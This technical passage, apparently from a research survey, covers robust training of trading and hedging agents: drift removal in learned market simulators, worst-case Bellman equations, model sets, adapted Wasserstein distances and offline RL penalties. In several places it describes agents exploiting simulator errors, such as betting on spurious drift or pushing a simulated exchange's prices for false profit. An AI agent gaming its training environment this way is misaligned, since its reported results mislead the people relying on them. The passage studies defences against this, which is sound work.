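Agents that minimised the average loss over the worst half or more of outcomes had largely stopped hedging and were betting on the drift. Agents that minimised it over only the worst 15% or less stayed close to the delta hedge, and where they departed from it, they reduced risk at a small average cost.

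François and colleagues also question whether drift removal is enough. They count a strategy as statistical arbitrage only if it scores better than doing nothing under the agent's own risk measure. The 50% agent's bet narrowly fails that test despite its large average profit, so removing only formal statistical arbitrage might not eliminate it. The objection does not apply to a full martingale measure, under which the bet's expected gain would be zero. But their results show that a strict risk measure can suppress speculation without any reweighting, at least in this market model.

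*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) applies a similar check to agents that hedge with both the stock and options. It compares them with a standard rule that also uses options, and finds no statistical arbitrage in the difference between the two on 100,000 new simulated paths.

### Later attempts to remove the drift

Path weights become less practical as paths get longer, because a few paths can end up with most of the weight. In *Risk-Neutral Market Simulation*, Wiese and Murray (2022) instead calculate the weights one step at a time and use them to train a second simulator that generates drift-free paths. The hedging agent can then train on unweighted samples.

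*DYSANOS* reports the most demanding recent test. Buehler and colleagues fitted a simulator to S&P 500 option prices on 891 days between 2022 and 2025, then tried to remove the drift from the index and 48 options on 100,000 paths. They trained a strategy on half of the paths to find any remaining drift, measured its average gain on the other half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped. The combined gain was 93 standard errors above zero in the original simulator. Setting every instrument's average return on each date to zero reduced this only to 41, because a strategy could still profit by reacting to market conditions. After the full method, the gain was 0.45 standard errors below zero, which is indistinguishable from no drift.

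The reweighting worked, but the reweighted sample was only as informative as 33,380 equally weighted paths. Calculating the weights took several hours on a fast graphics processor, and Buehler and colleagues had to adjust the calculation by hand. The weights apply only to these paths, so new paths would need new weights, and the result does not cover options outside the chosen 48. They call the procedure brittle and unsuitable for production.

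None of this is necessary when the simulator is a formula with an explicit drift, because the developer can set the drift to zero. Colombi and colleagues did the equivalent by generating their Heston paths under a martingale measure, and they caution that anyone training on paths with drift must check whether the agent is collecting risk premiums. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) sets the drift to zero in a simple stock-price model but treats the volatility as uncertain. It trains hedging policies on a range of volatilities, then tests them on historical data for S&P 100 stocks.

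## Does the guarantee carry over to a reinforcement-learning agent?

A weaker form of the superhedging guarantee holds for any reinforcement-learning agent, including one whose orders move prices. If the true market belongs to the model set, the agent's real expected result is at least as good as its worst expected result across the set. A superhedge covers the seller in every possible outcome, not only on average. The seller of a claim also has a liability to hedge, whereas an agent without one may get its best worst-case result by not trading.

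### Translating the terms

The seller in superhedging wants the least starting capital that covers the claim under every model in the set. The developer of a robust agent wants the largest number v for which some policy has an expected total reward of at least v under every model in the set. Write J_P(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under transition model P. The number the developer wants is then

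v\* = max_π min_P J_P(π)

where P ranges over the model set. This is the robust value.

| Superhedging | Robust reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Claim the seller must pay | Task, written as a reward |
| Starting capital | Promised result, with the sign reversed |
| Trading strategy | Policy |
| Set of price models | Set of transition models |
| Superhedging price | Robust value, with the sign reversed |
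| No loss in any possible outcome | Expected result at least as good as promised under every model |

The signs are reversed because capital is a cost and reward is a gain. In the market where a stock goes from 100 to 110 or 90, let the reward be trading gains minus the payoff of the call with strike 100. Holding half a share gives a reward of −5 whether the stock rises or falls, so the seller needs 5 at the start to break even.

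The last row changes the mathematics because superhedging uses the models only to determine which outcomes are possible, while the robust value also depends on the probability each model assigns to them.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

The modern theory of robust decision processes comes from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An agent that trusts its model can solve one by working backwards from the last date. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the expected value of the next state, under the best available action. This rule is the Bellman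 equation, and the robust version adds a minimum:

Vₜ(s) = max_a min_p E_p[rₜ(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. The law p ranges over all laws for s′ that the developer considers possible after action a in state s.

For each action, the computer finds the law under which that action does worst, then picks the action with the best worst result. The seller of the call spread worked backwards through two dates in the same way. If the agent runs indefinitely with a discount factor γ, the same equation holds without the dates, and each pass through the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. When γ is 0.99, about 460 passes cut the error by a factor of 100. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states, the robust calculation took almost twice as long as the ordinary one, and with 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long.

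The minimum can be pictured as the move of an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the model. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, an early summary of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui state that the order of moves does not affect the value. If the adversary committed to a model first, the agent's best reply would still earn only the robust value. Superhedging also has a duality theorem, but its dual problem involves no strategy.

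### Why the promise holds

Let π\* be a policy that attains the robust value, and let P₀ be the true model. If P₀ is in the set, then

J_P₀(π\*) ≥ min_P J_P(π\*) (a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at one of its members)

min_P J_P(π\*) = v\* (by the choice of π\*)

so the real expected result is at least v\*. The proof doesn't require the set to be convex or the prices to ignore the agent's orders. It also works for any other score that each model assigns to a policy, such as CVaR with its sign reversed.

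If the developer builds the set from data, it may not contain the true model. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) include, as an exercise, the matching statement that the policy delivers its promised result with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. With 95% coverage, the promised result therefore holds at least 95% of the time.

This remains true however many policies the developer compares. If the set contains the true model, the inequality holds for every policy at once, so the highest of 100 lower bounds is still valid. Picking the best of 100 policies by a single estimate, by contrast, favours the overestimated ones.

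The minimum can be hard to compute in practice. Grand-Clément proves that, for a general convex set, finding the worst expected reward of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If a developer trains a second neural network as the adversary and it finds a bad model but not the worst one, the resulting number is higher than the true worst case and the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Enlarging the set to make the calculation easier is safer, because it can only lower the guaranteed reward.

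### A range for the chance of a rise

In the earlier example of the 110/90 stock, a share earns 20p − 10 on average, where p is the chance of a rise. With p fixed at 0.6, an agent that owes nothing and cares only about expected profit buys up to its position limit. The table shows the agent's lowest expected profit when the developer instead allows p to vary over a range.

| Position | p from 0.45 to 0.65 | p from 0.55 to 0.65 |
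|---|---|---|
| Buy one share | −1 (at 0.45) | 1 (at 0.55) |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sell one share short | −3 (at 0.65) | −3 (at 0.65) |

With the wider range, the agent doesn't trade because the range includes 0.5, the probability at which the stock has no expected gain. The argument extends to any number of assets and dates, as long as trades don't move prices. If the model set contains a martingale measure, no policy can guarantee more than zero, which the agent can guarantee by doing nothing.

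With the narrower range, the agent still buys up to its limit. At 100 shares, its guaranteed expected profit is 100. If the true chance of a rise is 0.5, the real expected profit is zero before trading costs, so the agent is exploiting an error despite its robust training. If the true chance is 0.45, it loses 100 on average. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, which applied only to probabilities in the range. A more cautious agent, with exponential utility and the risk aversion of 0.1 used earlier, would still buy about 0.10 shares, half of what it buys when p is exactly 0.6.

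Now suppose the agent has sold the call. With the wider range, the best policy is to hold exactly half a share, even though the agent cares only about expected profit. Each share above a half lowers the worst case by 1, and each share below lowers it by 3. The developer gets the same hedge that drift removal produced, without reweighting any paths. With the narrower range, the agent holds the half share and then buys up to its limit.

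A policy earns at least its robust value on average if the true model is in the agent's range, but the robust value can still rank policies wrongly. If the true chance of a rise is 0.6, buying a share earns 2 on average, yet an agent with the wider range prefers to do nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls safety "cardinal" when the error in value is limited and "ordinal" when policies are ranked correctly. Robust training gives a cardinal guarantee, but only against overestimating the value. The paper's reversal theorem compares two fixed models, so it doesn't apply directly to a worst case that changes from policy to policy. The ranking in the stock example is still reversed.

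### When the adversary has too much freedom

The worst-case Bellman equation takes the minimum separately at each state and date. This is valid only if the adversary's choice at one state and date never restricts its choice at another, a condition called rectangularity. Iyengar took this condition from work in economics by Epstein and Schneider. The market models of Bouchard and Nutz, which allow every combination of permitted one-step laws, also meet it.

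In Bouchard and Nutz's theorem, the one-step sets are convex and can depend on the price history but not on the seller's trades. Iyengar's sets can change with the agent's action and need not be convex, but he assumes that states and actions are discrete.

Rectangularity can make the adversary unrealistically strong. Suppose a stock rises or falls by 10 on each of two days, and the probability p of a rise is unknown but the same on both days, between 0.45 and 0.65. A client offers the agent a fee of 1 to hold one share on the first day and be short one share on the second. For any fixed p, the expected trading gains cancel and the agent keeps the fee. But a rectangular adversary can set p to 0.45 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, which gives the agent expected losses of 1 and then 3. After the fee, its worst-case expected profit is −3, so it turns down a profitable offer.

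Iyengar gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third whatever the proportion. But a rectangular model may use one proportion for the announcement and another for the final colour. If the proportion can be anything, the model's chance of red can be as low as one ninth or as high as 1.

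Iyengar considers rectangularity reasonable when enough time passes between visits to a state for conditions to change, as in road traffic, and less reasonable when the agent returns quickly, as in a data network. A learned simulator's error probably resembles the data network case, because a fixed neural network repeats the same error all day.

Iyengar proved that an adversary that can change the law at every visit to a state does no better than one that must choose once, provided the agent always responds to a given state in the same way. An agent with memory can do worse against the adversary that changes the law. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin once and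 then sticks with whichever action works guarantees 4.29. If the rewarding action could change at every visit, knowing which action worked before would not help the agent.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proposes a less pessimistic uncertainty set in which a few common factors drive all the transition probabilities, so the adversary can't shift each state separately. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only rectangular sets allow step-by-step evaluation for every reward. Some factor models also allow it when rewards don't depend on the next state, but then a rectangular set gives the same answers. Trading rewards normally depend on the next state because profit depends on the next price. Developers can still use other sets with approximate methods, or accept the rectangular answer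 as a valid but low guarantee.

### Expected profit is weaker than certain cover

A robust agent can satisfy its guarantee and still lose money often. If p lies between 0.55 and 0.65, buying a share has an expected profit of at least 1 but loses 10 in 35% to 45% of cases.

How much this matters depends on the model set. If the set contains every probability distribution over the possible price paths, as in the pathwise approach, the worst expected result is the result on the worst path, and the robust agent is a superhedger.

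The two values can agree even for a smaller set. Suppose the set contains all the martingale measures consistent with it, and let π(Z) again be the superhedging price of the claim Z. A seller who starts with no money and follows the cheapest superhedge never ends below −π(Z), so the robust value is at least −π(Z). Under a martingale measure Q, the trading gains of any strategy average zero, so the seller's expected result is −E_Q[Z]. By the duality theorem, the worst such result over all Q is also −π(Z), so the robust value can't be higher.

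The robust value then equals the negative of the superhedging price. Other strategies may reach the same value while losing more than π(Z) in some outcomes, so an agent that maximises the worst-case expected result may not find the superhedge. A developer who cares about individual losses can score the agent by a risk measure instead, and the guarantee then applies to that measure.

### A profit-seeker can always stay out

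The seller of a claim can't avoid risk by doing nothing, because it still owes the payoff. An agent that only seeks profit can always earn zero by not trading, and a wide model set makes that its best policy. Robust training may therefore use a lot of computation only to produce an agent that doesn't trade.

Many trading tasks do involve an obligation. Suppose an execution agent must sell 100 shares over two days, starting at a price of 100, and selling n shares in a day lowers that day's price by n/50. Overnight the stock rises or falls by 10. Trained with p fixed at 0.6, the agent sells 25 shares on the first day and keeps 75 to benefit from the expected rise. Trained for the worst p between 0.45 and 0.65, it sells 62 or 63 on the first day. Its lowest expected proceeds over that range are about 9,856, compared with 9,800 for the first schedule. Robust training therefore still produces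 a useful schedule that relies less on the stock rising.

If an agent that seeks only profit refuses to trade, the developer can infer that the evidence behind the range doesn't establish which side of the trade is profitable.

### Prices that respond to the agent

The superhedging theorems of Bouchard and Nutz assume that trades do not move prices. Their duality depends on this assumption because it needs probability laws under which trading gains average zero whatever the seller holds. If trades move prices, a law under which buying ten shares has zero expected gain may give buying a thousand an expected gain or loss. The gain from running two hedges together may also differ from the sum of their separate gains, because together they move the price further than either would alone.

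Robust decision processes avoid this problem because the permitted laws for the next state can depend on the agent's order. The two-line proof still holds when they do, so the expected-value guarantee covers reactive simulators, provided the set of permitted laws includes the real market's response.

An agent could use a trick like those that worked in LOBGAN, the simulated stock exchange. Suppose it holds 100 shares and can place a large order that costs 30 in total and raises the simulated price by 1, for a profit of 70. If the developer allows for any price rise between 0 and 1, the worst case is a loss of 30, so the agent doesn't place the order. If the range is only 0.5 to 1, the worst case is a profit of 20, so the agent places it, and loses 10 if the real rise is 0.2.

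Choosing this range is harder than choosing one for volatility. As Coletta and colleagues point out, a researcher can run a simulator with and without an order and compare the prices, but in a real market only one of the two happens.

Nobody appears to have proved a superhedging theorem for learned simulators that react to the agent. *Hedging of Covered Options with Linear Market Impact and Gamma Constraint* (Bouchard, Loeper and Zou, 2017) derives a superhedging price for a trader who moves the market, but assumes that the size of the effect is known. The inequality for expected results is proved for reactive learned simulators, but guaranteed cover at a computable price is so far only an analogy.

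### Orders that nobody has placed

Prices move whether or not a seller trades, so the seller can estimate a range for volatility from past prices. But an agent chooses its own actions, and some of them may not appear in the data. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the width of the set to how often each transition was observed. If a stock rose in 60 of 100 past cases, the 95% interval for p, the probability of a rise, runs from about 0.50 to 0.70 and just excludes 0.5, so the agent buys. If it rose in 15 of 25 cases, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.79 and includes 0.5, so the agent does not buy. If an order has no past cases, almost any outcome is consistent with the data, so the worst case is usually very bad.

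This pessimism is useful when false profits come from unfamiliar situations, as they did for the agent that learned to push LOBGAN's prices. But the set must be wide in those situations. If a developer builds it from several networks fitted to the same records, all of them may make the same mistake about an unseen order. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also never learns which unfamiliar actions are good.

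### Worst-case proposals for general agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with the lack of exploration by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a list of possible world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also hand the decision to the mentor. Raising the threshold adds models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

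Cohen and Hutter proved two main results, both assuming that the true model is on the list. First, in the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Second, by setting the threshold high enough, the designer can bring the probability that the agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before as close to one as they like.

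The second result also requires a rich enough list of models. For an event that has never happened, the list must include a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives the lowest reward for ever. Past observations can't rule this model out, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in the set and avoids the event. A trading version might use a firm's existing execution program as the mentor and treat a new pattern of orders as the unprecedented event. That application is only an analogy, and the agent is idealised and ignores limits on computing power.

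Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in a series of online articles in 2020, relaxes the assumption that the true model is among the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability laws, and the agent maximises its worst-case expected utility over the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some regularities of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a trader's hypothesis might restrict volatility to a band without restricting drift.

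Without rectangularity, an agent that updates each law in the set separately when new information arrives may abandon a plan that it considered best at the start. Kosoy and Appel attach to each law a running total of the utility expected from events that have not occurred, and prove that an agent that updates both together has no reason to abandon its plan. This keeps the agent consistent without the two-urn adversary, but the agent can no longer use the simple calculation that depends only on the current state.

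Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns, for problems in which it repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes follow unknown sets of laws. The loss is measured against the best result the agent could have guaranteed had it known those sets, so the limits don't account for the extra profit that a less cautious agent might have made.

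## Which set of models should the agent be protected against?

The set of models should cover the simulator errors that an agent could profit from, but no standard way of building such a set covers them all. A range for volatility leaves out sudden jumps, for example, and reweighting simulated paths cannot add a path that the simulator never generates. Errors in how the simulator models the market's response to the agent's own orders are the hardest to cover, because the data may contain no similar orders.

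### What each kind of set covers

| Model set | How the developer builds it | Errors it covers | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter range | Lets parameters of a formula vary between limits | Wrong values of those parameters, such as volatility | Anything the formula cannot produce |
| Reweighting limit | Changes the probabilities of simulated paths, up to a limit on relative entropy or a similar measure | Good and bad outcomes in the wrong proportions | Paths the simulator never generates |
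| Wasserstein ball | Moves the simulated paths, up to a limit on the average distance | Paths with slightly the wrong shape | Large errors that occur often |
| Allowed paths | Lists the paths on which a hedge must work | Any wrong probabilities on those paths | Paths not on the list |
| Ensemble | Fits several simulators and uses the worst result | Errors on which the simulators differ | Errors they share |

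In the 110/90 market with a simulated 0.6 chance of a rise, a relative-entropy limit of 0.05 allows that chance to drop to about 0.44, so buying a share loses 1.1 on average in the worst case instead of earning 2. This limit only allows reweighting of simulated outcomes, so it excludes a fall to 80. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 allows a 1% chance of that fall, because moving 1% of the probability from 90 to 80 changes the price by 0.1 on average. However, this ball allows hardly any change in the chance of a rise. Lowering that chance to 0.44 means moving about 16% of the probability by 20, which requires a radius of about 3.1.

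The two methods therefore work well together. Schneider and colleagues combine them in one set, with a limit ε on movement and a limit τ on reweighting. They prove that when both limits are small and relative entropy measures the reweighting, the worst expected loss is approximately

average loss + ε × sensitivity + √(2τ) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss across paths, and sensitivity is how fast the loss grows when the paths move in the most damaging direction. For one share, σ is 9.8, so a τ of 0.05 adds about 3.1 to the expected loss, which matches the exact calculation. The half-share hedge of the call has the same loss at 110 and 90, so σ is zero and reweighting those prices cannot increase the expected loss, but a fall to 80 would increase the loss.

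A parameter range is easy to interpret, but every model in it shares the formula's assumptions. If Colombi and colleagues had trained their hedging agent on a range for all five Heston parameters, the set would still have contained no market with jumps. A list of allowed paths needs no formula, but someone has to decide how large a jump to allow.

Reweighting paths and moving them both require paths that exist before the agent trades. In a reactive simulator, the paths depend on the agent's trades, so the set of models instead needs to cover a range of market responses to those trades.

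### Small price moves that reveal large ones

The distance that defines an ordinary Wasserstein ball compares complete paths and does not account for what a trader knows at each date. Suppose the real stock stays at 100 on the first day, then goes to 110 or 90 with equal chances. In the simulator, it goes to 100.01 on the first day whenever it is about to rise to 110, and to 99.99 whenever it is about to fall to 90. No path differs from its counterpart by more than 0.01, so the two laws are only 0.01 apart. Yet an agent trained in the simulator can make almost 10 per share there without risk, by buying after the first-day rise and selling short after the first-day fall, while no strategy has an expected gain in the real market.

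*Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar pair of markets to show that a small Wasserstein distance is a poor guide to how well a strategy will transfer. Excluding laws with arbitrage doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, adapted here, the stock goes to 110 or 100 after the tiny rise and to 100 or 90 after the tiny fall, with equal chances in each case. The same strategy now loses 0.01 per share half the time, so it is not an arbitrage, but it still earns about 5 per share on average.

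This freedom can also make robust training too pessimistic. If a policy buys after small rises, an adversary can arrange for every small rise to precede a large fall, with almost no increase in distance.

Adapted distances restrict how paths in one market are matched with paths in the other. The match for the first day's price may depend only on what is known on the first day, and this rule applies in both directions. In the example, we can still match the real price of 100 with the simulated price of 100.01. But the simulated stock then always goes to 110, while the real one goes to 90 half the time. The average distance is about 10 instead of 0.01, so an adapted ball with a small radius excludes the misleading simulator.

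Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues build on an earlier distance of this type, the nested distance of Pflug and Pichler. Their version compares the predictable and unpredictable parts of price changes separately, which lets them treat continuous trading as well. They prove that if a hedge covers a claim under one law, some hedge with the same starting capital nearly covers it under a nearby law:

expected shortfall ≤ 6(k + L) × d

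Here d is the distance between the laws, k is the most shares either hedge can hold, long or short, and L is the most the payoff can change when the price path moves by 1. For a call and a limit of one share, k and L are both 1, so if d is 0.1, the expected shortfall is at most 1.2. The second hedge may differ from the first. A seller who keeps the first hedge gets a weaker bound, which also requires the positions to change smoothly with prices.

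The bound limits the average shortfall, not the worst one. The superhedging price can jump even when the adapted distance is tiny, because a nearby law may allow outcomes that the original law rules out. The position limit is also necessary. A stock that rises by 0.01 with probability 0.99 and falls by 0.01 otherwise is very close to a stock that never moves, but an agent that can buy a million shares of it has an expected profit of 9,800.

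*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which requires the matching to also respect a graph showing which variables influence others. Schneider and colleagues use an ordinary ball, so their adversary can use later prices to decide how to change an earlier one. If the ball contains the true market, the guaranteed result still holds, but it may be lower than necessary.

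### What past prices reveal about the worst outcome

A seller who wants a hedge that is certain to cover a claim needs to know which outcomes are possible. In *Robust estimation of superhedging prices*, Obłój and Wiesel (2018) studied how well one can infer this from past returns. The natural estimate of the superhedging price is the cost of the cheapest hedge that would have covered the claim for every recorded return.

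In the market where the stock can go to 120, 110, 90 or 80, the call with strike 100 costs 10 to superhedge. If the record contains no fall to 80, the cheapest hedge appears to be two thirds of a share, with starting capital of 6.67. A later fall to 80 would leave the seller 6.67 short. If such a fall has a 1% chance in each period, there is a 37% chance that a record of 100 periods doesn't contain one.

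Obłój and Wiesel prove that this estimate converges to the true price as the record grows but never exceeds it, so any error leaves the seller with too little money to superhedge. They also prove that no estimator can both converge to the true price for every law and guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that it stays above that price once the record reaches some length. This is because a tiny change in a law can add an extreme outcome, and no finite record can rule out an outcome that is rare enough.

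Using a Wasserstein ball around the record overcorrects by protecting the agent against too many models. However small its radius, the ball contains distributions that assign tiny probabilities to a price of zero and to prices in the millions. The only stock position that covers a call at all those prices is a whole share, which costs 100.

Obłój and Wiesel solve this by also limiting the martingale measures. A measure may give an event at most k times the probability that some law in the ball gives it. If k is 10, an outcome with a probability of 0.1% can have a weight of at most 1% in the price. CVaR has the same structure, since the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes is the highest expected loss under any law that multiplies probabilities by at most 10. As the record grows, the radius shrinks and k rises slowly enough that their product goes to zero. The estimate then converges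 to the true price for bounded continuous payoffs and some unbounded ones, and under a further condition it eventually stays above that price.

Another solution is to limit how far any single outcome can move, instead of limiting the average movement. That also gives an estimate that converges from above, but it requires returns to lie in a bounded range with no gaps and no regions of very low probability.

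Most of these results cover a single trading period and assume that the market's statistical behaviour is stable. Obłój and Wiesel note that their assumptions rule out structural breaks, trends and seasonal patterns.

An agent that needs only a good expected result has an easier problem. If moving the price path by a distance of 1 changes its loss by at most L, then its expected loss under any model in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is at most L × ε higher than under the model at the center, however extreme the outcomes in the ball.

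### A radius for a market that changes

Old data make an estimate more precise but may describe a market that no longer exists. Schneider and colleagues prove a coverage theorem that sets the radius of a Wasserstein ball with both problems in mind. They arrange N past price paths from oldest to newest and give path n a weight wₙ, with the weights adding up to one. The radius is

ε = ρD + [c₂ M^(−ν) + √(log(1/β) / (c₁M))]^(1/p)

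The term ρD allows for market drift, meaning gradual change in the law of prices, not the average return. The law may move by at most ρ between one path and the next, and D = (Σ wₙ(N − n + 1)^p)^(1/p) is an average age of the paths. The term in brackets allows for sampling error and depends on the effective sample size M = 1/Σ wₙ², which equals the number of paths when the weights are equal. The power p, which must be greater than 1, determines how the distance averages large and small movements. The constants c₁, c₂ and ν depend on p, the dimensions of the paths and the greatest distance between any two of them.

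With probability at least 1 − β, the ball around the weighted past paths contains the law of the next path. When it does, the worst-case guarantee holds for every hedge.

If p is 2 and the developer gives equal weight to the latest 100 paths, the drift term is about 58ρ. Using 400 paths raises it to about 231ρ, while the sampling term falls by at most 29% because ν is below ½. More history can therefore easily make the radius larger. For a given radius and drift rate, the weights that give the best coverage bound fall with the age of the path and reach zero beyond some age.

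The theorem assumes that past paths are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive months in one market and clearly false for overlapping windows. It also assumes that all possible paths are within a finite distance of one another. The most demanding assumption is the drift limit ρ, which restricts the largest movement of any path, not just the average movement. A new type of crash with a 1% probability would violate this limit if the crash paths were far from all earlier ones. Schneider and colleagues suggest estimating ρ with methods such as regime-switching models, but the theorem treats it as known.

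The past paths must also come from the market. Drawing a million paths from a learned simulator makes the sampling term small, but those paths contain no new information about the gap between the simulator and the market.

In their experiments, Schneider and colleagues chose the limits on movement and reweighting by performance on validation data, not by the theorem, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to the hedges they trained. They leave calibration from the theorem to future work. They also note that if a ball is calibrated, allowing limited reweighting as well keeps the coverage, because it only enlarges the set, but does not justify a smaller radius.

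Tuning a set for performance can shrink it until it no longer contains the true law. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) describes a method that reshapes a set to exclude laws under which the decision at hand would incur large losses. In portfolio tests, the set could lose the true law unless the optimisation included an explicit coverage requirement.

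### When every simulator makes the same mistake

Coletta and colleagues recommended judging a strategy by its worst result across several simulators, but this helps only if the simulators make different mistakes. Take the agent that holds 100 shares and can place a large order that costs 30 in total. Three simulators fitted to the same records might predict that the order raises the price by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Even the lowest prediction implies a profit of 60. If the records contain no such orders and the real rise is 0.2, the agent loses 10.

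Networks fitted to the same ten years of returns can all learn the same average return, even if it arose by chance. Fitting each network to a different random resample of those years would reveal this sampling error, but it wouldn't protect the agent against a later change in the market.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found that models can become less accurate together without disagreeing more. In a simulated robot task where a pusher moves a T-shaped block, they trained three neural networks to predict the next image in compressed form, then changed the physics partway through each run. On a suddenly slippery floor, the error in the predicted position of the block rose 2.79-fold, but disagreement between the networks fell by 23%. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, less often than its false-alarm rate of 5%. A change in lighting, which did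 not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The networks largely ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would have revealed the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect a more diverse ensemble to help. The error between each prediction and what then happened did reveal the change, roughly doubling on the slippery floor. A trading firm could run the same check on live prices, but only after the agent has traded.

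In trading, the equivalent remedy is to vary which inputs the simulators receive as well as their random starting points. Coletta and colleagues changed the inputs to LOBGAN in this way.

### Penalties that work like model sets

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record without further interaction, produced two well-known defences against simulator errors in 2020. Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide combinations of state and action into known and unknown. In practice, a combination counts as unknown if any two simulators in an ensemble make sufficiently different predictions. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, an agent that enters unknown territory goes to a final state called HALT and receives a negative reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty instead.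 The agent trains on the reward

r − λu

where u estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods can be read as robust training with an implicit model set. MOReL behaves as if the simulator were right about known actions and almost anything could happen after an unknown one. For MOPO, suppose the simulator's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most u, and the values of the best and worst next states differ by V. The true expected value is then at most uV below the simulator's estimate, so subtracting a penalty of uV gives a lower bound. For example, when the simulated chance of a rise is 0.6, buying a share earns 2 on average and its two outcomes differ by 20. If u is 0.1, the penalty is 2 and the expected profit after the penalty is zero, which equals the worst-case expected profit when the chance of a rise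 lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the connection closer for MOReL by defining the known region by the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. The method then depends on the whole set of plausible models, and an ensemble is only a sample of that set.

Yu and colleagues prove that their agent performs at least nearly as well as any policy that stays where u is small, provided u bounds the simulator's error. Such a bound is hard to compute. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that one version of the theory requires the policy's value function in the real environment, which developers do not have, so they use ensemble disagreement instead.

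That substitute can be far too small. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble of five networks that simulates a four-legged robot and penalises disagreement in the same way. Over 100 steps, disagreement tracked the relative size of errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. The five networks share most of their structure, and the published program gives each of them the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which keeps their predictions close together. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. A larger λ can correct a constant underestimate, but not one that grows with the length of the forecast. Singh did not train any policies, so the effect on an agent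 is unknown.

### Correcting the simulator instead

A penalty keeps the agent away from places where the simulator may be wrong, including places where it could have earned a real profit. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead corrects the simulator, using judgements about which of two simulated events is more realistic. Training makes the preferred event more likely under the simulator than the other one. The judge must assess realism rather than success, because someone asked which of two maze runs is better might choose one that passes through a wall to reach the goal sooner.

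Each judgement contains little information, so a simulator learned from scratch needed about a million of them to match the accuracy of one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained simulator and collects judgements mostly about states where an ensemble disagrees. The table shows the percentage of transitions the simulator predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after 1,600 judgements.

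| Maze size | Before correction | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In a longer test with 100,000 judgements, RENEW's error on a sliding-tile puzzle was half that of random questioning (0.21 against 0.42). On the box-pushing game Sokoban, random questioning made the trained simulator worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. In two control tasks with continuous states, random questioning did better when each question compared two candidates, but RENEW did better with eight candidates and far fewer training steps.

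A program with access to the true environment made all the judgements, so the experiments do not show that people could make them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not test whether an agent trained in the corrected simulator exploited it less.

Transferring the method to trading would be harder. An experienced trader might notice that something is wrong when one small order in LOBGAN lowers the price of all later sell orders, but would find it much harder to tell whether a price rise after a large order is 50% too big. RENEW also chooses its questions based on disagreement within the ensemble, so its questions would rarely cover an error that all the models share.

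### Planning with past forecast errors

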